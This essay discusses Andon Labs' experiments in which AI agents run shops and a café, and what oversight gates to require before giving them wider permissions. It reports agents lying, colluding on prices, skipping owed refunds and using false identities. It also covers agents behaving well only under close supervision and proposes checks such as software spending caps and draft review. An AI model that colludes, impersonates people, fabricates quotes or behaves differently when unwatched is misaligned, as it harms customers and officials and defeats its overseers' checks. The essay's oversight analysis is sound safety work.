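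Price floors and discount limits protect a shop from an agent that gives things away, but not from one that joins a cartel, because a cartel raises prices. The obvious remedy is a rule against messaging competitors about prices, but software or a reviewer can enforce it only if the agent can't reach competitors through channels they don't check.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard when the agent supplies the facts. If an agent asks to spend $800 with one supplier and attaches two higher quotes that it made up, the order will look sensible to the person reviewing it. An unpaid refund is even harder to catch, because the agent does nothing and so there is no request to review.

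The earlier checks are still useful, though. Opus 4.8 would have benefited from having a person check new suppliers before the first payment. Mona showed both kinds of fault, misleading officials and buying eggs that nobody could cook.

Andon Labs' explanations for good behaviour also make it harder to decide whether to remove a gate. When Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it seemed to be motivated mostly by fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs speculated that it avoided whatever was easiest to detect. If either reading is right, good behaviour under close supervision is weak evidence of how the agent will behave once the supervision ends.

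### Why simulated conduct is weak evidence

The models often identify their setting as a simulation, so their behaviour there may not show how they would act in a real business. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customer wasn't real, and Opus 4.8 considered whether the simulation allowed price coordination. Andon Labs had also told the models to "do whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance, which a model might reasonably interpret as permission to use aggressive tactics.

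But a decent shopkeeper given the same instruction would probably still pay refunds. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before doing it, so it had not simply assumed that different rules applied.

I would use the simulations as a list of things to look for in a live shop, not treat their rates as predictions. In the live businesses, Bengt and Luna hid that they were AIs and Mona used false names. This conduct was also misleading, and it was directed at real people, but none of the published incidents involves a cartel or an agent making up a supplier quote. Luna and Mona ran on models that aren't in the table, so we can't compare the same model in both settings.

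### For and against wider permissions

Andon Labs defends wider permissions with Backlund's argument that somebody should find out early what goes wrong. Hanna Petersson, who works there, told Euronews (2026) that the firm wants to see what ethical questions arise before AI employers become normal. The café supports this argument, because running it revealed that a missed deadline leads to a delivery at five in the morning, which nobody would have learned from phase one's simulated wholesaler.

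Some failures are visible before they do any harm. Mona's letter to the licensing department was already misleading as a draft, and a reviewer could have recorded the attempt and then blocked the letter. Sending it provided new information only about how the officials would react.

Willison (2026) objects that the café took time from people who never agreed to take part, such as the police officer who received the sketch and the suppliers who got repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY". He wants a person to approve any outgoing action that affects others. Officials deal with bad applications from humans every day and suppliers are paid for their trouble, so an occasional clumsy application or order is excusable. These reasons don't excuse using a false identity, which could also cause trouble for the employee whose name the agent used.

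Andon Labs protects the people who work for its agents. It is the legal employer in both businesses, people arrange the pay when Luna cancels a shift, and PYMNTS reports that nobody's livelihood depends on Mona's judgement alone. Andon Labs' monitoring protects outsiders less, because recording Mona's letter would not stop it from being delivered.

I think Andon Labs should let agents waste the company's money fairly freely, within a budget, but make them go through a person to deal with anyone who hasn't agreed to take part. It would still have learned most of what it did from the café, including from what happened with the eggs.

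### Evidence to ask for before removing a gate

For purchases, a reviewer should ask for a list of the orders a person would have refused and what they would have cost. The experimenters should also show that software enforces the spending cap and that the cap still holds when the agent splits an order. If the agent supplies its own price comparisons, someone needs to have checked a sample with the sellers.

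For email, the useful record is how many drafts a reviewer stopped or corrected. If the reviewer reads 300 typical drafts and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. (At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean drafts in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%.) An agent that sends 100 emails a week could still make nearly one serious error a week, which may be acceptable in questions about napkins but not in letters to the police. The count has to start again when the model changes, and some of the drafts should come from periods when the agent had no reason to expect a check.

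An agent's promises to customers should match the payment company's records before it handles refunds alone. Someone should read both its price list and its messages to competitors before it sets prices alone.

A reviewer assessing the agent's hiring should get evidence from the workers. It should show what candidates were told about the AI and any cameras, whether the agent applied the same rules to everyone, and whether a dismissed employee could appeal to a person who could reverse the decision. If the agent collected face data or other personal data, employees should have been able to refuse without losing anything except the gift from Amazon.
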